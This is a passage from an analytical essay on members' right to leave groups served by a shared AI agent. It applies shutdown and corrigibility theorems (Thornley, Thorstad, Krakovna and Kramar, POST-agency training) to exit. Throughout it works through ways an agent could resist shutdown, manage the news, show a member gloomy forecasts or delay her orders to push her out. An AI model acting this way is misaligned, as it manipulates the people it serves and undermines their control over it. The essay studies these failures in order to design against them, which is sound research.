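Chloe leaves overnight if the fee is 20 but gives notice if it is 11. Her exit with notice still lowers the total, so a fee of 20 would be better if the members could enforce it. Since they can't, the lower fee avoids most of the damage from an overnight exit. An agent that controls the warehouse could make leaving overnight much harder, which would let the members enforce a higher fee, but it would also make Chloe easier to trap.

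If the exit fee is higher than the loss a departure causes, the remaining members have a motive to force someone out. Suppose the wholesaler changes its discounts so that Ana and Ben would lose only 5 if Chloe left, while the fee remains at 20 and the floor under her settlement applies before the fee. They would then gain 15 from her exit. Chloe gets 30 as a member and would keep 20 after paying the fee, so she stays. But if Ana and Ben instruct the agent to fill their orders first until her payoff falls to 19, she does better by paying the fee and leaving, which gives her 10 less than she originally had.

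The members could agree to give an outsider any part of the fee above the real loss, so that Ana and Ben would not profit. They could also waive the fee if the others had worsened the leaver's terms in the preceding months, much as employment tribunals treat a resignation under intolerable conditions as a dismissal. Someone other than the agent would have to judge such cases, because the agent would by then be working for Ana and Ben.

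Waiting periods and requirements for large majorities can also delay or prevent a departure. The charter that joined Serbia and Montenegro in 2003 let either leave after three years, and Montenegro left peacefully in 2006. Nevis may leave its federation with Saint Kitts if two thirds of its voters agree. In 1998 only about 62% voted to leave, so the two islands stayed together.

### Penalties between automated agents

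In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) proposed exit fees for contracts that software makes for its owners. Each side could withdraw at any time, for any reason, by paying the other a penalty named in the contract. They preferred this to listing what happens in every possible future, because the owner rarely knows all the possibilities and their combinations soon become too many to write down. Sometimes only one side can observe the event that matters, and it may lie.

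In one example, a customer needs a job done and a supplier could do it. Each will later receive one outside offer. The customer's offer is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, and the supplier's any price from 0 to 110. If they wait, the customer expects to pay 50 and the supplier expects to earn 55, so no binding contract suits both.

Sandholm and Lesser then set a price of 52.5, with a withdrawal penalty of 30 for the customer and 20 for the supplier. The customer now pays 45.8 on average and the supplier earns 61.7. Both do better because each can accept an unusually good outside offer and pay the other the penalty out of the gain.

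The supplier withdraws less often than its penalty alone would suggest. Suppose it has an outside offer of 80 and must announce its decision before the customer does. If it withdraws, it nets 60 after paying its penalty. If it waits, there is a 22.5% chance that the customer will withdraw, in which case the supplier takes the 80 and collects another 30. Otherwise it earns 52.5 under the contract. Waiting is worth 65.4 on average, which is more than 60, so it waits. It withdraws only if its offer is above 87.0, even though the contract price plus its penalty is only 72.5.

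Each side can have a reason to wait for the other in this way, even when they decide at the same moment. So a contract can survive even when both would willingly pay to leave it. Sandholm and Lesser prove that contracts with penalties can still be better for both parties than binding ones if the penalties are well chosen. Their proofs assume that each side knows the odds of the other's outside offers, which shopkeepers usually wouldn't know.

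The shopkeepers could reach the same deadlock. If Ben and Chloe both want to leave, and whoever leaves pays a fee to the others, each would rather wait for the other to go first and collect the fee. Meanwhile, the agent keeps buying for all three shops. The members could require anyone who leaves within, say, three months of another member to hand back her share of that member's fee. The agent should also keep members' questions about leaving private, because Ben could otherwise learn that Chloe seems ready to leave and wait for her to go first.

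### Exit rights that run as code

Some blockchain organisations already build a right to exit into their software. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps a common treasury in a program that pays out when members vote for a proposal. Moloch DAO, which began in 2019 to fund work on the Ethereum blockchain, lets a member "ragequit" by destroying her shares in return for the same proportion of the treasury.

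After a proposal passes, the program waits a week before carrying it out. Members who did not vote for the proposal can leave during that week, before any of their money is spent on it, while those who voted for it must stay until it has been processed. A majority can therefore spend its own share of the treasury but cannot easily spend the share of a minority that is paying attention.

This protection puts more of the cost on the majority. Suppose ten members have 10 each in the treasury and vote six to four to spend 30. If the four opponents leave with their 40, the other six pay 5 each instead of 3. Moloch's original program limits this effect by cancelling a proposal if departures leave less than a third of the shares that existed when members voted for it.

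Nouns DAO adopted an exit right for groups in 2023. It auctions one digital collectible, called a Noun, each day and puts the proceeds into its treasury. Each Noun carries one vote. Holders who want to leave place their Nouns in escrow, and once a fifth of all Nouns are there, they can start a new organisation, or "fork", which receives a matching share of the treasury. Other holders then have a week to join them. Anyone in the fork can then cash out their share.

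In September 2023, holders of just over half of Nouns DAO's tokens, called Nouns, left in its first fork and took about $27 million with them. Some disliked how the DAO was spending its money. Others were traders who had bought Nouns for less than their share of the treasury so they could join the fork and keep the difference. Paying departing members their full share protects an unhappy minority, but it also rewards people for joining only to leave. An exit fee or a minimum period of membership would have made that trade less attractive.

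The fork did not reduce the amount of treasury behind each remaining Noun, because every leaver took a proportional share. The shopkeepers can't easily copy this, because part of what they share is a bulk discount, which shrinks when anyone leaves, and a program can't pay out a third of it. The fork is also a weaker right than Chloe's because of its threshold of a fifth. A lone dissenter could sell her Noun at the market price but could not take her share of the treasury, whereas Chloe's notice counts even if nobody joins her.

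### The cake that exit takes away

An exit right can also prevent agreements that members would have liked to make. Critch and Russell illustrate the stakes with an example in which a robot will divide a cake between its two owners, Alice and Bob. The whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

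If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give the whole cake, worth 30 to either of them, to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers this bet to an even split.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If it weighs Alice and Bob about equally, it splits the cake whatever the colour, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth 30. If it gives one of them more than two thirds of the weight, that person gets the whole cake every time. Critch and Russell prove that every such robot leaves at least one owner worse off than the bet does.

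Their main theorem gives the rule that a Pareto-optimal agent must follow instead:

current weight = starting weight × probability that the member's beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed

Alice and Bob each start with a weight of one half. When the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the robot gives it all to her. The robot also judges each member's prospects by that member's own beliefs. Critch describes the result as a device that settles bets, because Alice accepts less weight in cases she thinks unlikely in return for more weight in cases she expects.

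Critch and Russell include no exit right, noting only that the principals must remain willing to uphold their contract after it has settled their bets. Suppose the loser may leave once the colour is known and take half the cake as a settlement. Bob leaves with half if the cake is red, and Alice does if it is green. Each gets 20 in either case, so the exit right turns the bet into an even split.

| When a member may leave with half the cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
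|---|---|---|
| Never | 27 | 27 |
| Only before anyone sees the colour | 27 | 27 |
| After seeing the colour | 20 | 20 |

The option to leave before seeing the cake does no damage, because each member expects 27 from staying and 20 from leaving, so neither wants to use it. The option to leave late does partial damage if it succeeds only some of the time. If the loser has a probability q of leaving with half the cake, each member expects 27 − 7q.

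The lost 7 points may not be a real loss. The bet pays 30 in total whatever the colour, while the even split pays 40. An observer who thought red and green equally likely would expect the bet to pay Alice and Bob 15 each, and would see a late exit as an improvement. The gain from 20 to 27 exists only because Alice and Bob disagree, and at least one of them is badly wrong. Alice would also have a good reason to want her half back if Bob had secretly visited the bakery. Members who want the agent to respect their own judgement will still count the increase as a gain.

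The shifting weights make leaving more tempting the longer a partnership lasts. Suppose Ana and Chloe start with equal weights, and three events occur that Ana had thought 80% likely and Chloe only 40%. Ana's weight is now eight times Chloe's, which leaves Chloe with 11% of their combined weight. If Chloe can still leave with half of what they own, she probably will. Ana would foresee this, so she would have had no reason to agree to less weight if Chloe's forecasts came true. If members can leave at any time with a settlement that ignores past bets, they may be able to agree only on fixed weights.

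A floor that guarantees each member half the cake at every moment has the same effect. The members could apply this floor to most of their assets and let the weights shift only over the rest, which would limit how much anyone could lose from a bad forecast.

They could also bar exit for short periods around particular events. Chloe might be free to leave until the agent places the Christmas order, and again once the season's accounts are done. She then couldn't back out of a bet after losing it, or threaten to leave to win concessions while the others depend on her. Moloch's week of waiting is similar because it lets members leave before the group commits their money.

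While exit is closed, however, Ana and Ben can mistreat her without fear that she will leave. The closure therefore needs an exception for mistreatment, and an outsider rather than the agent should decide when it applies. The exception matters more the longer the closure lasts, and a partnership with bets running all year would have no natural time to allow exit.

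## Which impossibility results about shutdown apply to exit

None of the devices described so far meets all five conditions for exit, perhaps partly because some of the conditions conflict. Several authors have proved that an agent cannot combine certain attractive properties when it comes to shutdown. Their proofs rest on premises about one operator and one switch, so they apply to Chloe's exit only if those premises still hold when her notice replaces the switch.

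### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the chance of a press, not what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed. By the First Theorem, which assumes six conditions, an agent that prefers one of these two futures will reliably try to bring it about by preventing or causing a press.

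| Condition | Meaning | Does it hold for exit? |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer. | Yes, unless designers add a compensating term |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its next choice and judges its present options accordingly. | Yes, but it must predict choices it will make under a changed objective |
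| Indifference to attempted manipulation | The agent cares about what follows, and not about whether it tried to interfere. | Yes, unless designers train it to dislike interfering |
| Indifference to shifts | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference. | Yes |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. | Yes |
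| Better chances | It prefers a higher chance of the better prospect. | Yes |

In Thornley's setting, pressing the button also ends the agent's run, but the proof uses only the agent's ranking of the two futures. The post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* likewise treats the button as a switch from one goal to another and shutting down as a detail, which describes exit well. The relevant ranking is the one the agent has before Chloe decides. It puts staying 16.7 points above leaving with the dropped objective and 10 points below leaving with the rescaled one.

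The theorem also assumes that the agent's interference changes only the chance that a member leaves. This premise is less secure, because members leave for reasons. In the earlier example in which only Chloe knew how the coin had fallen, the project was worth 88 on average when she chose to stay. If the agent kept her in regardless of what she knew, the average would be 70. Interfering therefore also changes what the project is worth on average if she stays, so the theorem no longer applies as proved. This offers little reassurance, since the agent can still work out whether it gains by keeping her in. The same gap exists for shutdown, because operators also have reasons for pressing the button.

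The Second Theorem shows that making the two futures equally attractive is a fragile way to escape the First Theorem. It assumes option set independence, transitivity and completeness. Completeness means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or rates them exactly equal. Under these assumptions, if two prospects are equal and one is improved, the agent prefers the improved one. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in a short life or a long one. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent can be neutral about at most six.

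Three shopkeepers can form seven memberships: all three, any of three pairs, or any one alone. With six grades of result under each, there are 756 comparisons between results under different memberships. The agent can be neutral about at most 126 of them, or one sixth, which is the same proportion as before, but the designers now have to balance seven objectives instead of two.

The First Theorem also assumes that the agent can interfere without giving anything up. The Third Theorem drops this assumption and shows that a patient agent will make sacrifices to interfere. Thornley's example is a fact-finder that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If a life that ends today with 50 facts is no better or worse than one that ends tomorrow with nothing added, the agent will give up today's 50 facts to survive and find the 101.

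The argument doesn't depend on what happens after the event, so it also applies to an agent that keeps running. With the dropped objective, a perfectly patient purchasing agent would give up almost 167 points now to keep Chloe for ten more seasons. If it valued each season at half the one before, it would give up about 17. With the rescaled objective, the patient agent would give up almost 100 points to be without her for the same ten seasons. Making the agent less patient would reduce the problem, but an agent that signs leases has to be patient.

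One condition of the Third Theorem treats two histories as equally good if the agent scores the same at every step and the button is pressed at the same time in both. For exit, the scores would have to include Chloe's settlement, or the agent would rate a history that ruins her as highly as one that doesn't.

Training the agent to dislike interfering would break the third condition in the table. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general or strong enough. Training against particular tricks, such as building a decoy button, might teach the agent to avoid only those tricks. This doubt is more serious for exit because good service and interference are already hard to tell apart there.

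In a footnote, Thornley assumes that all humans want the same things, and concedes that this is false. The theorems do not depend on this assumption, but the usual reason for studying shutdown does. If an agent always did what people wanted, it would shut down whenever they wanted, so the shutdown problem arises only because alignment may fail. But when Chloe wants to leave and Ana and Ben want her to stay, no agent can do what all three want, so members would need an exit rule even if alignment succeeded completely.

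### When one member asks and the others object

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad replies that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request can change an agent's behaviour. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request changes the agent's beliefs, because people who ask for a shutdown have probably seen a danger. It also changes the agent's options, because carrying on now means disobeying, which an agent that cares about human preferences will dislike.

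The change in beliefs gives the agent less reason to let Chloe leave. Thorstad discusses agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, where a small rise in the probability of disaster can outweigh everything else. From Chloe's notice, the agent usually learns only that she is doing badly under the arrangement. As the off-switch game showed, an agent that adds up everyone's payoffs will still keep her if the others would lose more from her leaving than she would gain.

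Even though the agent respects requests, it needs the rule that Chloe's notice alone is enough for her to leave, because Ana and Ben can ask it to keep her.

Even with that rule, the reply covers only what happens after she gives notice. Suppose the agent has the dropped objective and loses 20 points if it ignores a valid notice. Releasing her is then worth 53.3 and ignoring her 50, so it releases her. But it scores 70 if she never asks to leave, so it still has a reason to show her gloomy forecasts. A commenter on the betting proof discussed below makes the same point about shutdown, that an agent whose goals include both staying on and obeying has a reason to make sure nobody asks it to shut down.

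Thorstad also drops the requirement that the agent not cause shutdown requests, since it might be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown before a catastrophe. Dropping the same requirement for exit would let the agent deliver Chloe's orders late until she gave up and left. Thorstad's reply therefore supports the duty to honour notice, but not the bans on preventing and provoking notice.

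Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) about what agents learn in training. The theorem concerns a new situation in which one action leads to shutdown and others lead to states that the agent can revisit forever. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a revisitable state makes a sufficiently patient agent prefer to keep running. With many revisitable states, most possible reward functions favour continuing to run, so an agent equally likely to have learned any of them will probably resist shutdown.

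Thorstad objects that they are not equally likely, because trained systems generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. Even without that objection, the proof fails for exit because shutdown leads to one final state with one reward, whereas Chloe's departure leads to many states, some of which the agent can revisit. Swapping a single reward therefore does not necessarily make her departure unattractive.

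### Contracts that pay out if Chloe leaves

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* concerns two conditions that sound easy to combine.

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- Weak indifference: if one action is better than another when the event happens, and also better when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, whatever either action does to the chance of the event.

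In the original example, a courier carries bets between two countries at war and persuades whichever king he visits to surrender. An analogous case for exit would have two brokers who sell the agent contracts on Chloe's departure, with any payout going to Ana and Ben. The first broker criticizes the group in front of Chloe, after which she leaves with probability 90%. The second praises it, and she leaves with probability 10%. The first broker charges 1 for a contract that pays 10 if she leaves, and the second charges 1 for a contract that pays 10 if she stays.

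| Choice | Value if she stays | Value if she leaves | Chance that she leaves | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, contract on staying | 10 | 0 | 90% | 1 |
| Critic, contract on leaving | −1 | 9 | 90% | 8 |
| Admirer, contract on leaving | 0 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Admirer, contract on staying | 9 | −1 | 10% | 8 |

Sane betting requires the agent to prefer the second choice to the first, since the critic visits either way and 8 is more than 1. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the third to the second, because 0 is more than −1 and 10 is more than 9. The agent must also prefer the fourth to the third under sane betting, and the first to the fourth under weak indifference. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both conditions here.

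The proof needs one utility function that applies whether or not the event happens. A joint agent's objective changes when a member leaves, but Ana and Ben belong to the group in both cases, so their gains provide a common measure. The proof extends to every utility function that ranks some outcomes above others, and applies to exit without changes.

A compensated agent keeps weak indifference but no longer bets sensibly on whether a member will leave. Suppose Chloe has a 30% chance of leaving, and an insurer offers to pay Ana and Ben 15 if she does. The policy is worth 4.5 to them, but the agent won't buy it at any price, because the compensating term cancels the payout and leaves only the premium. The term also cancels losses from her exit, so the agent would sell the same policy to an outsider for a fraction of a point and would accept an exit charge of any size.

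The members could forbid the agent from trading in contracts that depend on who is a member. That would stop the insurance sales, but a bulk discount for three shops also depends on who is a member, so the ban could not cover every contract the agent signs.

Sane betting is not obviously worth keeping in full either. A commenter describes an AI that can raise human intelligence through careful studies, or faster through a virus that also makes people love the AI. If nobody would press the button in either case, an AI that satisfies the condition would use the virus. Similarly, the purchasing agent might have two plans that each leave a 5% chance that Chloe leaves, one because it serves her well and the other because it hides the prices other shops pay. An agent that satisfies the condition would choose whichever plan earns more, even if that is the one that hides the prices.

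### Preferences only between histories with the same membership

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) drops the completeness assumption. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Lacking a preference here means choosing at random, which is different from rating two things equal. Someone torn between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be torn if the mint comes with chocolate chips. Similarly, improving one of two trajectories of different lengths never makes the agent prefer it, so the Second Theorem does not apply.

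Thornley adds that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as a customer with no preference between flavours won't pay the shop to rig a free draw. Suppose allowing shutdown yields one paperclip if the agent stops early and three if it stops late, while resisting yields none if it stops early and two if it stops late. Resisting makes a late stop so much more likely that it produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2. The agent still allows shutdown, because doing so yields more paperclips whether it stops early or late.

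When an action is better at one length and worse at another, the agent adds up the action's expected utilities for all the lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Designers set the scale of utility for each length in training. The agent therefore behaves as if each length had a probability that its actions can't change.

To train such agents, Thornley and coauthors proposed a reward called DReST, short for discounted reward for same-length trajectories. The agent plays a game repeatedly and earns less each time it repeats a trajectory length. It cannot observe or remember the lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing at random. Thornley reports that the method worked well in simple learning agents in 2025. *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to deep reinforcement learning. Thorstad reports that the agents in that paper came close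 to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness in small grid worlds.

For exit, the agent would have preferences only between histories with the same membership, where the same people give notice at the same times. Thornley mentions a suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that such preferences could be used wherever designers want an agent to compare outcomes within a context but never across contexts, and membership is a context of this kind. Such preferences also allow the agent's goals to change when Chloe leaves. Benavoli and colleagues, by contrast, require that the ranking of tasks not depend on the shutdown instruction. A joint agent breaks that requirement when Chloe's exit changes a deal that helps Ana by 1 and harms Chloe by 15 from bad to good.

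Training would be harder, however. Over 20 weeks, a single agent can stop in any week or not at all, which gives 21 possible lengths. If three members can each leave in any week or stay throughout, there are 9,261 possible membership histories.

The design improves on the compensating term in one respect, because the agent gives some weight to histories in which Chloe leaves. With weights of 0.8 on staying and 0.2 on leaving, pooling the assets gains 0.8 and loses about 2.7, so the agent refuses. This works only if the objective for the histories in which she leaves counts her settlement. Defining departure by a signed notice also helps, because the purchasing agent would still have reason to stop Chloe's shop from going bankrupt, just as Thornley points out that an agent neutral about a shutdown signal still has reason to avoid accidents.

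The guarantee against resistance holds only if resisting always hinders the agent in some way. Thornley expects this to be true in almost every case, because effort spent on resisting can't go toward the agent's goal. The exceptions are mostly accidents, such as a paperclip factory built on top of the button, and Thornley recommends having several buttons. For exit, exceptions arise in ordinary business, such as the three-year contract with a discount for all three shops. The agent signs it if the discount outweighs any weighted loss when Chloe leaves. Giving her several ways to send notice would not change what leaving costs her.

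### The coin again

Suppose staying is worth 100 if a fair coin lands heads and 40 if it lands tails, and leaving is worth 90 on heads and 30 on tails. The agent puts a fixed weight of 0.8 on histories in which Chloe stays.

| When she leaves | Value given that she stays | Value given that she leaves | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For reasons unrelated to the coin | 70 | 60 | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68 |
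| On tails only | 100 | 30 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 86 |

The agent gains 18 points by arranging for her to leave on tails. The true average is then 65, since she stays for the 100 half the time and leaves for the 30 the other half. This is managing the news again, because although the agent ignores how likely each membership is, the value it assigns to each still depends on which coin tosses go with it.

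Thornley's exact rule uses an unweighted sum, so the result depends on the scales. If a point counts equally in both histories, both sums are 130 (70 + 60 and 100 + 30), and the agent gains nothing by linking her departure to tails. With a weight of w on staying, it gains 30 × (2w − 1). If w is below one half, the gain is negative and the agent prefers that she leave on heads.

Equal scales do not solve the problem in every case. If leaving protected the group from part of the risk, so that it was worth 70 on heads and 50 on tails, the equally scaled sums would be 130 and 150. Equal scales also make the agent plan as if Chloe had an even chance of leaving. It would turn down a lease that gains 5 if she stays and loses 10 if she leaves, even if her chance of leaving were only 5%. A weight near the true chance leads to sensible planning, but because most members stay, it also gives the agent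 a reason to manage the news.

Thornley accepts that these agents manage the news and works through a case in which one can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the news is good. The robot raises expected earnings given a late shutdown from 2.5 to about 3.3, so the agent builds it when it is free. If it costs 1, the agent doesn't. Thornley expects little trouble in practice, for four reasons:

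- The agent has to bind itself before the news arrives, because afterwards it won't pay to interfere.
- Binding itself uses resources.
- The cheapest way to do it is probably visible, so people can respond.
- Where it isn't visible, the agent will probably commit itself to shutting down on all but the best news, which is fairly harmless.

These replies are weaker for a joint agent, which can rely on members' tendency to leave after bad news. To make a member leave, it only has to report losses promptly and gains late, which may have no downside for the agent and may look like ordinary bookkeeping. The last reply is the weakest, because in the joint case it describes an agent that drives her out after every ordinary year and keeps working for Ana and Ben.

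The same is true of Thornley's answer to recklessness. A neutral agent will steal 2 dollars instead of earning 1, even if the theft makes an early shutdown almost certain and loses its user 100 dollars later. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it. Suppose the purchasing agent scores 70 if Chloe stays and 60 if she leaves. Selling her customer list adds 1 point in either case but raises her chance of leaving from 1% to 99%, which lowers the true average from 69.9 to 61.1. The agent sells the list anyway, because it scores 71 instead of 70 if she stays and 61 instead of 60 if she leaves. Ana and Ben can retrain the agent afterwards, but Chloe will already have left.

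### The charge of lost performance

Thorstad compares these agents to someone who refuses to pay tax because, jailed or not, they would rather have kept the money. That reasoning ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. In one of the grid worlds, an ordinary agent presses a button that delays shutdown and uses the extra time to collect both coins. A perfectly neutral agent does this only half the time. It still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. Thorstad notes that the loss has no upper limit, since the game's designers can make any number of coins available only after the button is pressed. Thorstad also notes that Cullen and colleagues know about the problem.

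The purchasing agent would lose performance in the same way. Suppose drafting fairer terms for Chloe would lower its score by 1 point but cut her chance of leaving from 50% to 10%. If staying is worth 70 points and leaving is worth 60, drafting the terms would raise the agent's average score from 65 to 68. The agent declines because drafting them lowers its score by 1 whether she stays or leaves. If staying were worth 1,060, declining would lose about 399 points.

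Some of this loss follows from what the members asked for, since an agent that makes no effort to keep Chloe also makes no effort to scare her with gloomy forecasts. Ana and Ben can still draft the offer themselves. The objection is strongest when only the agent knows that a better deal exists, because then nobody else can propose it. A duty to tell all the members about such deals would recover much of the loss, but it would need a separate rule, because a neutral agent has no reason to look for them.

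### Each result applied to exit

The models of treaties, federations and breakable contracts by Heitzig, Bednar and others are already about withdrawal, so they need no substitution. The table covers the other main results.

| Result | For exit | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues: a fixed payoff gives a reason to prevent or cause the event | Unchanged | The same inequality sets the thresholds. |
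| Soares and colleagues: a compensated agent pursues its old goals before the event and its new ones after | Unchanged | Armstrong proved a version for agents that keep working. |
| Soares and colleagues: a compensated agent neglects shutdown | More force | The settlement can vanish while notice still works. |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke: corrective rewards keep behaviour optimal before and after a change | Under a condition | The change must come at a known time. |
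| Carey and Everitt: compensation secures obedience to actual requests | Under a condition | Nothing the agent does may mislead the member or make leaving worse than her neutral level. |
| Nayebi: five ranked scores secure safe behaviour in one round | Under a condition | A score must protect the settlement until the member has received it. |
| Nayebi: no procedure can check every altered agent | Unchanged | Pooling a member's assets can serve as the violation. |
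| Huemer: strict priority leads to absurd caution about risk | More force | A settlement depends on prices and fires, so its risk is rarely the same under two plans. |
| Benavoli and colleagues: designers can rank obedience and tasks independently | Fails | The ranking of tasks changes when a member leaves. |
| Empty core: no division may satisfy every group | Unchanged | The result already concerns groups that can leave. |
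| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: an uncertain agent lets the human decide | Under a condition | The leaver must gain at least what the others lose, or pay for their loss. |
| Neth: misleading signals can end deference | More force | Members with different interests can gain by lying. |
| Garber and colleagues: more information can make an agent defer more or less | Under a condition | The proofs need a shared payoff, so nobody else may lose by the exit. |
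| Carey: an agent with a wrong model can ignore instructions | Unchanged | It treats notice as a mistake. |
| Agrawal and colleagues: agents that defer alone also defer together | Under a condition | The value of their actions must add up, and they must still answer to one person. |
| Orseau and Armstrong: Q-learning is safely interruptible | Fails | A departure changes the reward, and no override of actions can represent that. |
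| El Mhamdi and colleagues: deleting interrupted steps removes the bias | Fails | Members often leave because of the outcome. |
| Critch and Russell: weights must shift towards the better forecaster | Under a condition | Losers must not be able to leave with a full settlement once they know the outcome. |
| Thornley: an agent acts on its preference about the event | Under a condition | Interfering must not change what the member's staying reveals. |
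| Thornley: ties between outcomes are fragile | More force | There are more memberships to balance. |
| Thornley: patient agents pay to interfere | Unchanged | The proof works whatever follows the departure. |
| Thorstad: a request changes the agent's beliefs and preferences | Under a condition | The member's word must count alone, and the agent must not influence whether she gives it. |
| Krakovna and Kramar: most learned rewards oppose shutdown | Fails | A departure leads to many further states. |
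| *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* | Unchanged | Those who remain provide a common measure of utility. |
| Thornley: neutral agents do not resist | Under a condition | Holding a member in must always cost the agent something. |
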